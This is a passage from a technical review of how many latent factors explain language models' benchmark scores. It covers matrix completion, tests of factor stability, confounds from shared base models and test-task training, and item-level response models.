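Zeng and Papailiopoulos then compared 84 combinations of a score transform and a prediction method. The one they chose, which they call BenchPress, predicts the logit of a score as the sum of an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a rank-2 correction. Its median error on hidden scores is 4.6 points. This isn't strictly a test of their claim that two numbers largely determine a model's scores, because BenchPress fits three numbers for each model, its offset and its two weights in the correction. They also kept the rank from the Soft-Impute experiment without varying it.

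Other methods predict about as well without factors. Predicting each benchmark from the few that correlate best with it gives a median error of 4.7 points, although this works for only 79% of the hidden scores. The language model GPT-5.5 also has a median error of 4.7 points when given the scores of five similar models with all names removed. With the real names, its error falls to 3.5 points, possibly because it has memorized some published results.

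To interpret the two components, Zeng and Papailiopoulos completed the table at rank 2 and decomposed it. All 133 benchmarks have loadings of the same sign on the first component, ranging from 0.042 to 0.097; if the loadings were all equal, each would be 0.087. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank highest on this component, and small or old models rank lowest. Because three quarters of the cells are estimates, they also compared this ranking with the reported scores alone. Scores on 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it.

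They interpret the second component as a contrast between domains, with coding and long-context tests at one end and competition mathematics and agentic web search at the other. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher on it than the much stronger GPT-5.5. Four of the five models at the coding end are versions of Claude. Epoch AI's analysis also has a component with Claude models at one end, but agentic tasks are at that same end, while agentic search is at the opposite end here. The two components are therefore probably different.

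The second component could also be partly an effect of curvature. The false component in the earlier example had the hard benchmark and the weakest and strongest models at one end, and the middle model at the other. The BenchPress component looks similar. The end with the 2026 mathematics contests has four small models and GPT-5.4, one of the five strongest in the table. The other end has several older coding tests and models of middling strength, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Five models at each end are too few to tell. A plot of all 84 models on both components would be more informative, because curvature would appear as a U shape.

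Predicting a new release's scores is harder than filling gaps for models already in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 models released in 2025, up to GPT-5.1, predicting each model's scores from earlier models and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, these medians count the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the median over all 30 is only about the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20.

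In August 2026 the BenchPress table grew to 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 15.0% of the cells filled. The method still works on this larger, emptier table, with a median error of 4.4 points. The update reports no new comparison of ranks, though the BenchPress paper says a third factor may emerge as the table grows.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* tests MatrixFormer, a pretrained network that doesn't assume a fixed rank, on four tables of benchmark scores. MatrixFormer learned to fill gaps by training on more than a million synthetic tables, only some of them strictly low-rank. The tests held out a tenth of the models at a time, revealed each one's scores on up to 15 benchmarks, and compared MatrixFormer's predictions with those of a linear method based on the correlations between benchmarks. The errors below are root mean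 squared errors with 15 benchmarks revealed, in standard deviations of a benchmark's scores.

| Table | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| MTEB (text-embedding models) | 263 × 56 | 77.3% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| BenchPress, February 2026 | 83 × 49 | 33.8% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| Merged from nine collections | 118 × 114 | 31.1% | 0.608 | 0.717 |

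Simple correlations are enough on the two densest tables. On the early BenchPress table, the linear method does hardly better than guessing each benchmark's average, and even MatrixFormer is typically off by almost a standard deviation. These results are compatible with a median error of 4.6 points because they use squared errors, which give large misses the most weight, while a median ignores how large those misses are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median because a few of their errors are very large. A couple of factors may therefore describe most scores well and still miss the cases where a model is unusually good or bad at something.

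### Why the counts differ

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the number of factors.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Basis for the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of models specified in advance | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Epoch AI | At least 8 scores each | Those since 2023, from a set of 39 | Parallel analysis | 1, and 1 borderline |
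| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Component variance above 1 | 1 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Error on hidden scores | 2 |

An analysis can only find abilities that its benchmarks measure. Burnell and colleagues included four direct tests of language modelling, and these define one of their three factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos include no such test among their 133 benchmarks, so that factor can't appear in their table.

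The range of ability among the models matters just as much. Suppose ten benchmarks measure ten unrelated skills, and a model's score on each is its general level of progress plus an independent deviation. If the standard deviation of the level across models is three times that of the deviations, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.9 and the first component explains 91% of the variance. Among models released within a few months of one another, the level might vary only half as much as the deviations. The correlations would then be 0.2 and the first component would explain 28%, although the skills are the same.

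Correlations also mean little when they are based on few models. In the BenchPress table, GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web search, but only five models have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos explain that these are all frontier models, and whichever is strongest overall tends to lead on both tests.

Averaging scores before the analysis hides narrow abilities. Suppose general ability accounts for 10% of the variance in the answers to a typical item, an ability specific to the benchmark for 2%, and the item's own peculiarities for 88%. In the average of 100 such items, the peculiarities mostly cancel, and general ability accounts for 78% of the variance. Averaging five such benchmarks into one category score raises the figure to 95%. Most leaderboard studies start from benchmark averages, and some of these cover very mixed content.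 Burnell and colleagues, for instance, treat MMLU as one score, although they note that some of its subjects test knowledge and others reasoning.

Some stopping rules can hardly detect a second factor when the first is very large. Krakauer keeps components with a variance above 1. His first component has a variance of 4.50 out of 5, so the other four share 0.50 and none of them could exceed 1. His wider data may contain more than one factor, because the coding test HumanEval has a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro.

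Parallel analysis has a milder form of the same problem. In random data for 156 models and ten benchmarks, the second component has a variance of about 1.3. If one factor explains 75% of the variance in the real data, the other nine components share the remaining 2.5 of a total of 10, an average of 0.28 each. The usual version of the method counts a second component only if its variance exceeds 1.3, more than four times that average, so it would exclude an ability that explains a tenth of the total variance.

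Choosing the number of factors for prediction can give a different count than choosing it for explanation. A factor improves predictions only if its benefit outweighs the error in estimating it, and estimates are poor when three quarters of the table is missing. Rank 2 therefore means that two factors improve predictions for the BenchPress table, and the models may have more than two abilities.

The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an earlier project in which Ruan and colleagues used principal components of scores on seven benchmarks to predict how 77 models would do on other tasks. Three components worked best, although the first explained about 80% of the variance. The thesis argues that such components are hard to interpret.

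### One ability or many that improve together

Almost all the studies find a large first factor with positive loadings on every benchmark, but they disagree on what it means. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and that ability is the only one developers can raise. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each need separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

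In the example with ten unrelated skills, the general level could be one ability or the total effort a developer has put into all ten. The correlations would be identical in either case, and the tables of scores would be nearly the same. Ilić and Gignac raise a similar question in their paper's title, which asks whether the general factor indicates "artificial general intelligence or achievement". In people, achievement usually means what someone has learned, for instance at school.

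If there is one deep ability, a model's general score should predict how it will do on a new and unusual task. Otherwise, the score predicts this only if the developer happened to train the model for something similar.

Model size complicates both readings, because larger models tend to score higher on most tests. This is why the thesis attributes the dominant factor to size, which is a design choice rather than an ability. But size can't be the whole explanation, because in Ilić and Gignac's data the number of parameters explains only 25% of the variance in the general factor, even when the fit allows for a curve. The amount and quality of training data may account for some of the rest.

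The thesis also points out that a large general factor doesn't show that a benchmark measures a specific ability. A benchmark that measures mathematical ability in particular should correlate more strongly with other mathematics tests than with history or geography tests. If all the correlations are about equally high, the scores provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Such an ability could still exist, because developers who improve their models' mathematics and history at the same pace would produce the same correlations.

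Both worlds have historical precedents. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models became good at many language tasks by learning to predict ordinary text, and soon outperformed specialised systems. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds stronger evidence in how much developers spend on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills transferred easily. But developers might spend this money even if the training transfers well.

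Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual they have not seen in training and checking whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect.

Comparing models before and after training on a single skill would be a more direct test, since in a deep world the other skills should improve as well. Burnell and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this comparison. Models with instruction training tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which is hard to explain with a single ability. But the InstructGPT models that dominate both factors were also trained on human ratings of their answers, so instruction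 training may not be the only cause.

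## Whether the factors survive a change of benchmarks or models

A factor is of little use if it disappears when someone adds ten benchmarks or a new family of models. A factor can be stable in several senses. In the invented table below, three analyses each reduce scores on the same four benchmarks to two components.

| Analysis | Component | Knowledge | Science | Coding | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
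| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

X and Y share a first component, but their second components are unrelated. X and Z have no component in common, but X's components are the sum and difference of Z's, so both pairs describe the same two-dimensional subspace. A reader would interpret X as a general ability and a lean towards knowledge, but Z as two separate skills. Claims that the first component, the subspace or the named skills are stable are therefore different, and they get harder to establish in that order.

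### Angles and congruence

Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. Their cosines are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular components of length 1 that span the two subspaces. For X and Y the cosines are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0° and 90°. For X and Z both cosines are 1, so both angles are 0°.

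The largest angle matters most, because a small first angle only shows that the subspaces nearly share one direction. Some overlap is also unavoidable when a mode has few entries. With four harnesses, two three-component subspaces always share at least two dimensions, so at least two of their three angles are zero regardless of the scores.

The congruence coefficient, which carries Tucker's name, compares single components instead. For two columns of loadings x and y, it is

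φ = Σ x_j y_j / √(Σ x_j² · Σ y_j²),

the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one study and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 in another. The top of the fraction is 1.17 and the bottom is √(1.49 × 1.02) = 1.23, so φ is about 0.95. That looks like an excellent match, but the factor explains 36% of the third test's variance in one study and 4% in the other. The third test has largely dropped out.

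Congruence is high here mainly because all the loadings are positive. Two long lists of unrelated loadings, drawn at random between 0.4 and 0.9, also have a congruence of about 0.95. A general factor will therefore pass this test almost automatically. A simple check is to shuffle the benchmark labels in one column and recompute φ. In the example, the possible values are 0.87, 0.91 and 0.95, and the observed value is the highest, but not by much.

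Before computing congruences, analysts usually rotate one solution towards the other. If L₁ and L₂ are the two loading matrices and L₂ᵀL₁ has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the rotation that brings L₂ closest to L₁ in squared distance is UVᵀ, known as the Procrustes rotation. It turns Z's components into X's exactly, raising the congruences from 0.71 to 1. High congruence after such a rotation is evidence for a shared subspace, but not for stable skills, because the second solution's axes were chosen to match the first's. A test of named skills requires rotating each solution to simple structure separately, then matching only the order and signs of the factors.

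### Splitting a three-way array

In a Tucker model, each mode's components can be checked only by splitting a different mode. Take 100 models, 50 benchmarks and 4 harnesses, with ranks (3, 3, 2):

1. Divide the models into two halves, keeping all versions of the same base model together. Centre each half separately and fit the same ranks to both.
2. Compare the benchmark components of the two halves by their three principal angles and the harness components by their two. The model components have no models in common, so there is nothing to compare.
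3. Split the benchmarks instead and compare the model components. Near-duplicate benchmarks belong in the same half.
4. For the core, use the axes from the full data in both halves. Re-estimate the 18 core entries in each half by least squares and see whether the large ones keep their size and sign.
5. Repeat with many random splits, and shuffle the labels in one half to find the angles that chance alone would give.

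Step 4 is lenient because the axes come from all the data. Predicting held-out scores is a stricter test. The core, benchmark components and harness components from one half of the models define three score profiles over the 200 combinations of benchmark and harness. For each model in the other half, the analyst uses some of its scores to estimate three weights, one for each profile, and then predicts the rest. This test needs no alignment because rotating the components doesn't change the predictions.

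A bootstrap gives an interval for each loading and core entry. The analyst draws 100 models at random with replacement, refits the decomposition, rotates the result to match the full-data solution, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Drawing whole families of models is safer than drawing single models, because models in the same family share errors. For benchmarks, leaving out a whole domain, such as every mathematics test, is more informative than resampling, because benchmarks are not a random sample. With only four harnesses, the analyst can leave out each one in turn.

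### Eight factors from 44 tasks

The most detailed stability study of language model factors is *From Benchmarks to Skills*, in which Maimon and colleagues ran 60 instruction-tuned models from 24 families on 44 tasks. They averaged each score over three prompts and fitted a common factor model with varimax rotation. They chose the number of factors by combining two criteria, keeping components with a variance above 1 and a threshold of 85% of the total variance. This gave eight factors, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

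They then changed the analysis in several ways, rotated each result to match the original solution, and measured the angles between the two. They count angles of up to 25° (a congruence of about 0.91 or higher) as strong similarity.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 or 7 factors instead of 8 | Skills merged or disappeared, with angles of 43° to 60° |
| 9 or 10 factors | The original eight turned by at most 26°, and the extra factors were redundant |
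| A random 30% of models removed, five times | Angles under 14° |
| One task removed at a time | Angles of at most 2.4° |

The angles for six and seven factors are surprisingly large. In principal component analysis, the first six components always lie inside the space of the first eight, so every principal angle between the two subspaces is zero. Common factors usually nest almost exactly too. The reported angles therefore probably compare individual factors rather than whole subspaces. If so, they show that the named skills depend on the number of factors, which was chosen using rules of thumb.

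Removing one task is a weak test when 43 others remain, several of them near-duplicates. Removing models is a better test, but it compares 42 models with the full set of 60, which includes them. If sampling errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, two independent samples of 60 models would differ about 2.2 times as much as a subset of 42 differs from its parent set. An angle of 14° would become about 30°, which is outside the paper's limit.

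Maimon and colleagues compared factors across separate groups of models on MTEB, a leaderboard for text-embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers for search and comparison. In each of five rounds, they fitted six factors to 80% of the models and, separately, six to the remaining 20%. The first three factors, which they interpret as factual retrieval, sentiment and intent, and semantic similarity, were highly stable. The fifth and sixth each differed by more than 70° between the two groups, so the two versions of each factor were close to unrelated. The small size of the 20% groups may explain part of this.

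The sixth factor also had weak loadings and no recognisable theme, although its variance was larger than random data would produce. Passing a test against random data evidently does not guarantee that a factor is reproducible. With ten factors extracted, most of the shared ones stayed within 5° of their original directions, while the additional ones moved by more than 70°.

New models are a harder test of the factors than random subsets. Maimon and colleagues fitted the eight factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The mean squared error was 0.10 for the earlier models and 0.32 to 0.42 for the newer ones, on a scale where each task's scores have a variance of about 1. They conclude that the newer models' skills mostly fall within the space described by the existing factors.

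That conclusion seems too optimistic. A separate test left out 20 models one at a time and reconstructed each one's scores from only 12 tasks, with a mean error of 0.095. Leaving a model out therefore adds very little error when the remaining models include its contemporaries. The larger error for newer models suggests that their scores depart from the old subspace, though a few unusual models account for the largest departures. BenchPress's median prediction errors on new releases don't establish whether the old subspace still fits new models, because a method can predict most scores well from the first component alone.

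### How far the names can be trusted

The evidence for some of the eight factor names is weak. The two highest positive loadings on "social and ethical judgment" are 0.38 for a test of detecting toxic comments and 0.33 for the knowledge test MMLU. The factor explains only 14% of the variance in the toxicity test (0.38 squared). Someone who saw only these loadings might not think of ethics.

Maimon and colleagues asked language models to suggest names for the factors based on the tasks with the largest loadings, then refined the names by hand. Different prompts led to the same interpretations, which shows that the naming procedure is consistent. But every prompt started from the same loadings, so this doesn't test whether the factors would reappear in other data.

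They also compared their factors with principal components of the same scores. The congruences ranged from 0.29 to 0.93, and the models' scores on matching dimensions had rank correlations of only 0.49 to 0.73. Much of the disagreement could come from comparing rotated factors with unrotated components, which can look different even when they span the same subspace. Removing tasks or models changed the principal components less than the factors, but the researchers don't count this as an advantage because they attribute it to small contributions from many tasks. The same caution should apply to the stability of their own factors.

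Adding benchmarks can make the components harder to name. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), in which Ruan and colleagues used three components, warns that such an analysis "depends heavily on the set of models and benchmarks chosen". *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the analysis with 32 benchmarks. Five components explained about 97% of the variance, so the scores were still close to a low-dimensional subspace. The fourth component seemed to combine mathematics and coding, but the study could not match the components to clear-cut topics the way the earlier work had.

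An analyst can avoid the problem by attaching each skill to a benchmark in advance. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a fixed order that begins with MATH, the instruction-following test IFEval, the common-sense test HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard, so a model with four skills has one for each of these tests. This makes the names stable by design, which is convenient for prediction. However, replacing MATH with another mathematics test could give a different "mathematical skill".

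### Predicting a subtask the factors have not seen

If factors represent real capabilities, they should help predict results on tests that weren't used to find them. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns checks this on the 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks, leaving out each one in turn and estimating capabilities from the other 18. Kearns relates these estimates to scores on the left-out subtask using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, then predicts the scores of the top 20%. This is demanding because it requires extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones.

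Predictions from model size alone have a mean squared error of 3.561 on transformed scores. The error is lower, at 1.473, for predictions from five principal components, a method based on the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues. It is 1.156 for Kearns's combined model, which has five common factors that depend on model size and an error term for each subtask.

It is uncertain whether the combined model predicts better than the principal components. It has the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but one subtask, ordering events in time, accounts for 70% of the total difference. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637 from a test that treats the two sets of errors as separate samples. A paired test is more suitable because both sets cover the same subtasks, but it still gives a p-value of about 0.18. Kearns compared the combined model with an ordinary factor model only on how well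 they fit the observed scores, so the prediction test can't show whether building size into a factor model improves its predictions.

Both methods predict far better than size alone, so scores on some subtasks help predict scores on others. This supports a shared subspace, at least within one benchmark whose subtasks all use multiple choice. It is weaker evidence for the later factors, because Kearns did not test how well the first component predicts alone.

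The first component is robust in these data, explaining at least 73% of the variance whichever subtask was left out. When Kearns also removed the part of each score that parameter count predicts, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance of the first component fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19. As in Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounts for only part of the general component.

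### Shared base models

Most models on open leaderboards are fine-tuned from a much smaller number of base models. This can create correlations that have little to do with how abilities depend on one another. Suppose versions of a strong base model average 70% on both mathematics and instruction following, while versions of a weak one average 40% on both. Within each group, half of the versions score five points above the group's average on mathematics and five points below it on instruction following, and the other half do the reverse. The correlation between the two tests is −1 within each group but 0.8 across all the models.

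If the weaker base model averaged 60% instead of 40%, the overall correlation would be zero. The factors would change too, even though the trade-off in fine-tuning stayed the same. Comparing random halves of the leaderboard wouldn't reveal the problem, because both halves would contain versions of the same two base models.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the base model as a confounder, a common cause that makes other variables move together. Their ICML paper, *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, analyzes the scores of more than 1,500 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They describe the scores as weighted sums of a few latent capabilities and, after controlling for the base model, look for causal relations among the capabilities. In their resulting model, general problem-solving affects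 instruction following, which affects mathematical reasoning.

The case for controlling for the base model is much stronger than the case for this particular causal chain. The causal interpretation assumes that the relations are linear and that no other important common cause remains. Developers may, for example, add instruction data and mathematics problems in the same round of fine-tuning, which would improve both abilities without either causing the other. Six benchmarks are also few for identifying three capabilities. Fine-tuning base models on instructions alone and then testing their mathematics would directly test one link in the chain.

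### Training every model before the test

Another common cause is how much a model has been trained on a type of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating. Task-relevant pretraining data need not include any actual test questions to give a model an advantage over models trained without such data. If one developer's models have had more training on mathematics test tasks than another's, the difference will appear in every random half of a leaderboard, so the resulting factor will replicate very well.

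Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to even out this preparation in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They took 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that have their own training questions. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested each on the matching benchmark. They also tested the original models.

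The benchmarks' rankings of the models became much more alike after training. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from an average of 0.52 to 0.76 and increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, a typical pair of benchmarks put two models in the same order 76% of the time before training and 88% afterwards. The components also changed.

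| Share of variance | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, original | 70% | 13% | 4% |
| All models, after training | 86% | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen models, original | 74% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen models, after training | 93% | 2% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that one factor dominates a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after suitable training, and that the later components may largely reflect unequal exposure to the tasks. Their experiment keeps the models and benchmarks the same and changes only the training, so any change in the components must come from the training. Resampling could not have supported this conclusion, because it leaves every model's training history unchanged.

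The effect of the training is less clear. Over the full set of models, the ratio of the first component's variance to that of all the rest rose by a factor of 2.6. Differences in specific skills may have shrunk, the models may have moved further apart in general ability, or both. The models could have moved apart because larger ones might learn more from the same fine-tuning. Percentages of variance can't separate these explanations, but the variances of the original, unstandardised scores could help. The percentages also don't show whether the second component still points in the same direction after training, but principal angles would.

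One result suggests that fine-tuning didn't create the common factor. Zhang and colleagues ranked the original models by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none could have seen in training. For base models, this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78). For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, perhaps because instruction tuning improves test scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

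The choice of benchmarks may exaggerate the agreement. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with training. They left out another because its original ranking of the models conflicted with nearly all the others, which they attribute to an unusual prompt. The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so one would expect a large general component. The comparison before and after training is still fair in both respects, because it uses the same models and benchmarks.

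Some structure specific to mathematics may remain. The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, originally had a tau of 0.55, no higher than their agreement with many other tests. After training, their tau was 0.84, while their average agreement with other categories was between 0.66 and 0.77. This would be expected if unequal practice had obscured a mathematical ability. But MathQA agreed just as closely with a test of common sense, at 0.85, so two benchmarks are too few to establish such an ability.

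The method needs training data, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to the models' weights. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training data by adapting each model with reinforcement learning at test time. This also makes the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA more similar. Because the adaptation uses the test set, the study also tests the models on separate questions to check that they have not merely overfitted.

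Training before testing may also change how developers prepare for benchmarks. *Leaderboard Incentives* models this preparation as a game and proves that current benchmarks lead to no stable outcome, so some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. If every model is tuned before the test, a unique stable outcome exists under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by latent quality. The theorem assumes a single latent quality, so it is not evidence that models have only one.

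Even if unequal practice fully explains the later components, they may still matter to users. A model that has practised coding really is better at coding, and someone who plans to use it without further training needs to know that. The same component could mislead someone choosing a model to fine-tune, since the advantage may disappear once every candidate has had the same training.

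## What studies of individual test items find

Two models can have similar benchmark averages but behave in opposite ways. On Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench Hard task about whether someone is telling the truth, the models BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma score 49% and 51%. BgGPT gets all 122 questions with the correct answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the correct answer "No" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma does the reverse. Presumably BgGPT always answers "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answers "No".

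Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found these two among 1,348 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which they compared on 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard items. A factor analysis of averages can't detect such a difference. Suppose half of the models always answer "Yes" and the other half always answer "No" on a task whose correct answers are evenly split between the two. Every model scores 50%, so the averages have no variance to explain. In a centred table of models by items, one component explains all the variance, with positive weights on the "Yes" items and negative weights on the "No" items. A least-squares fit would find this component, but an analyst might mistake it for an ability that helps on half of the questions.

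The bias doesn't always average out. In Navigation, another BIG-Bench Hard task, the correct answer is "No" for 145 items and "Yes" for 105. A model that always answers "No" therefore scores 58%, and one that always answers "Yes" scores 42%.

### A map of models and items

Standard item response theory gives each model a single ability, so a more able model has a better chance on every item. Luo and colleagues use a latent space item response model, which also gives each model and each item a position on a two-dimensional map:

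logit(p) = θ + β − d.

Here p is the probability that a model answers an item correctly, θ is the model's overall performance, β is the item's easiness, and d is the distance between the model and the item on the map. If θ + β is 2, a model one unit away from the item has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a model three units away has a 27% chance. The procedure estimates the positions from the right and wrong answers, without any information about tasks or wording. Items end up close together if the same models do unexpectedly well on them.

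The map is closely related to a two-component model. If the formula used the squared distance, it would expand into a term for the model, a term for the item, and products of their coordinates. The first two would merge with θ and β, leaving a table of rank 2. With the plain distance this holds only roughly, so a low-rank fit to the logits might need extra components. Rotating the map doesn't change the fit, so its axes have no more meaning than those of an unrotated Tucker model.

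To see what nearby items have in common, Luo and colleagues counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task shared its correct answer. They rescaled this count so that 0 is the agreement expected if the answers were shuffled within tasks, and 1 is perfect agreement. They then refitted the map with answer effects, which raise or lower a model's logit depending on which answer is correct. One version has 41 effects per model, and another has a separate effect for every combination of task and answer.

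| Correct answers | Items | Map alone | With answer effects | With answer effects by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 937 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| True or False | 250 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Valid or Invalid | 250 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Option letters | 4,074 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Numbers | 250 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A value of 0.96 means that about 98% of an item's neighbours share its answer. So for yes-or-no questions, the positions within a task mostly reflect the answer key.

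The map also contains other information that helps predict models' answers. In a separate test with 100 models, Luo and colleagues hid 57,400 answers at a time and predicted them from the rest. Adding the map to a statistical model that already had an effect for each task and answer lowered the average prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, with an improvement in all ten rounds.

### Scoring the letter or the text

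Because items with different correct answers might also differ in content, Luo and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with 18 models and 2,399 items from BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). In the first condition, the prompt lists lettered options, and the evaluator picks the letter the model gives the highest probability. The second condition uses the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the full option texts. The third also scores the texts but leaves the letters out of the prompt.

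Scoring the answer letters instead of the answer texts raised neighbour agreement by 0.063 in a set of 17 models, with a 95% interval from 0.037 to 0.095. Adding an eighteenth model, which has 360 million parameters and scores near chance, increased this estimate by 44%, to 0.091. Printing the letters without scoring them had little effect, if anything a slightly negative one. The questions are the same in every condition, so the increase must come from the scoring rule. But the rule also changes the length of the strings it compares, and longer strings tend to have lower probabilities.

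When the researchers reassigned the answer letters but left the options in place, models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same letter in only 19%, so a preference for particular letters can't be the whole explanation. Models may have kept some of those options because of their position, which didn't change.

These data form a crossed array of 18 models, 2,399 items and three scoring conditions. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate map to each condition. A Tucker model could use the same item components for all three and leave the scoring conditions uncompressed, so that the core has one slice per condition. A component that reflects the answer key should then have larger entries in the slice for letter scoring, while one that reflects a real skill should have similar entries in all three. With 18 models this test would be rough, but it would be impossible with only a table of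 benchmark averages.

### Removing the answer effects from a ranking

A small Phi-3 model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answer nearly the same number of the 5,761 items correctly (3,253 and 3,239), but on 37% of the items exactly one of them is right. Luo and colleagues ranked the 1,348 models by overall score, with and without the contribution of the answer effects. Leaving it out moves the Phi model from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th.

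These movements depend heavily on a convention. Adding a constant to all 41 of a model's answer effects and subtracting it from θ does not change any predicted probability, so Luo and colleagues fix the constant by making the 41 effects average zero for each model. But 17 of the 41 effects are for the possible answers to a single counting task, which makes up only 4% of the items. If the effects averaged zero over items instead, every model's answer contribution would be zero, and leaving it out would not change any ranks.

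In the controlled comparison of 17 models, the ranking from letter scoring had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from text scoring without letters. Removing the estimated letter effects from the letter-scoring ranking lowered the correlation to 0.88. Scoring the texts directly is therefore a better way to learn how models rank under text scoring than applying this correction.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

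A correct-answer component spans the items of a single benchmark. Hardy and colleagues asked whether belonging to the same benchmark explains how items on the same leaderboard correlate. They analysed 4,287 submissions on all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks, which together have more than 20,000 items. Since that is too many to fit at once, they drew a small random sample of items from each benchmark, fitted six candidate structures to the combined sample, and repeated this 400 times.

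| Structure | Assumption | Misfit (RMSEA) | Held-out accuracy | Fit (CFI) | Fit with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| General factor | One ability for everything | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.76 | – |
| Hierarchical | A general ability acts through the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, freely correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
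| Bifactor | A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

RMSEA is the root mean square error of approximation, and lower values are better. Held-out accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. These figures are weighted averages over the samples; the medians are lower, at 0.91 for the bifactor structure and 0.90 for independent factors. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which no items correlate. Analysts usually want a CFI of at least 0.95, which none of the structures reaches.

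Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor structure because it balances fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation. In every sample, a statistical test favoured it over all the simpler structures, but favoured the correlated bifactor over it. The researchers consider the correlated version too flexible and use it only as an upper limit on fit.

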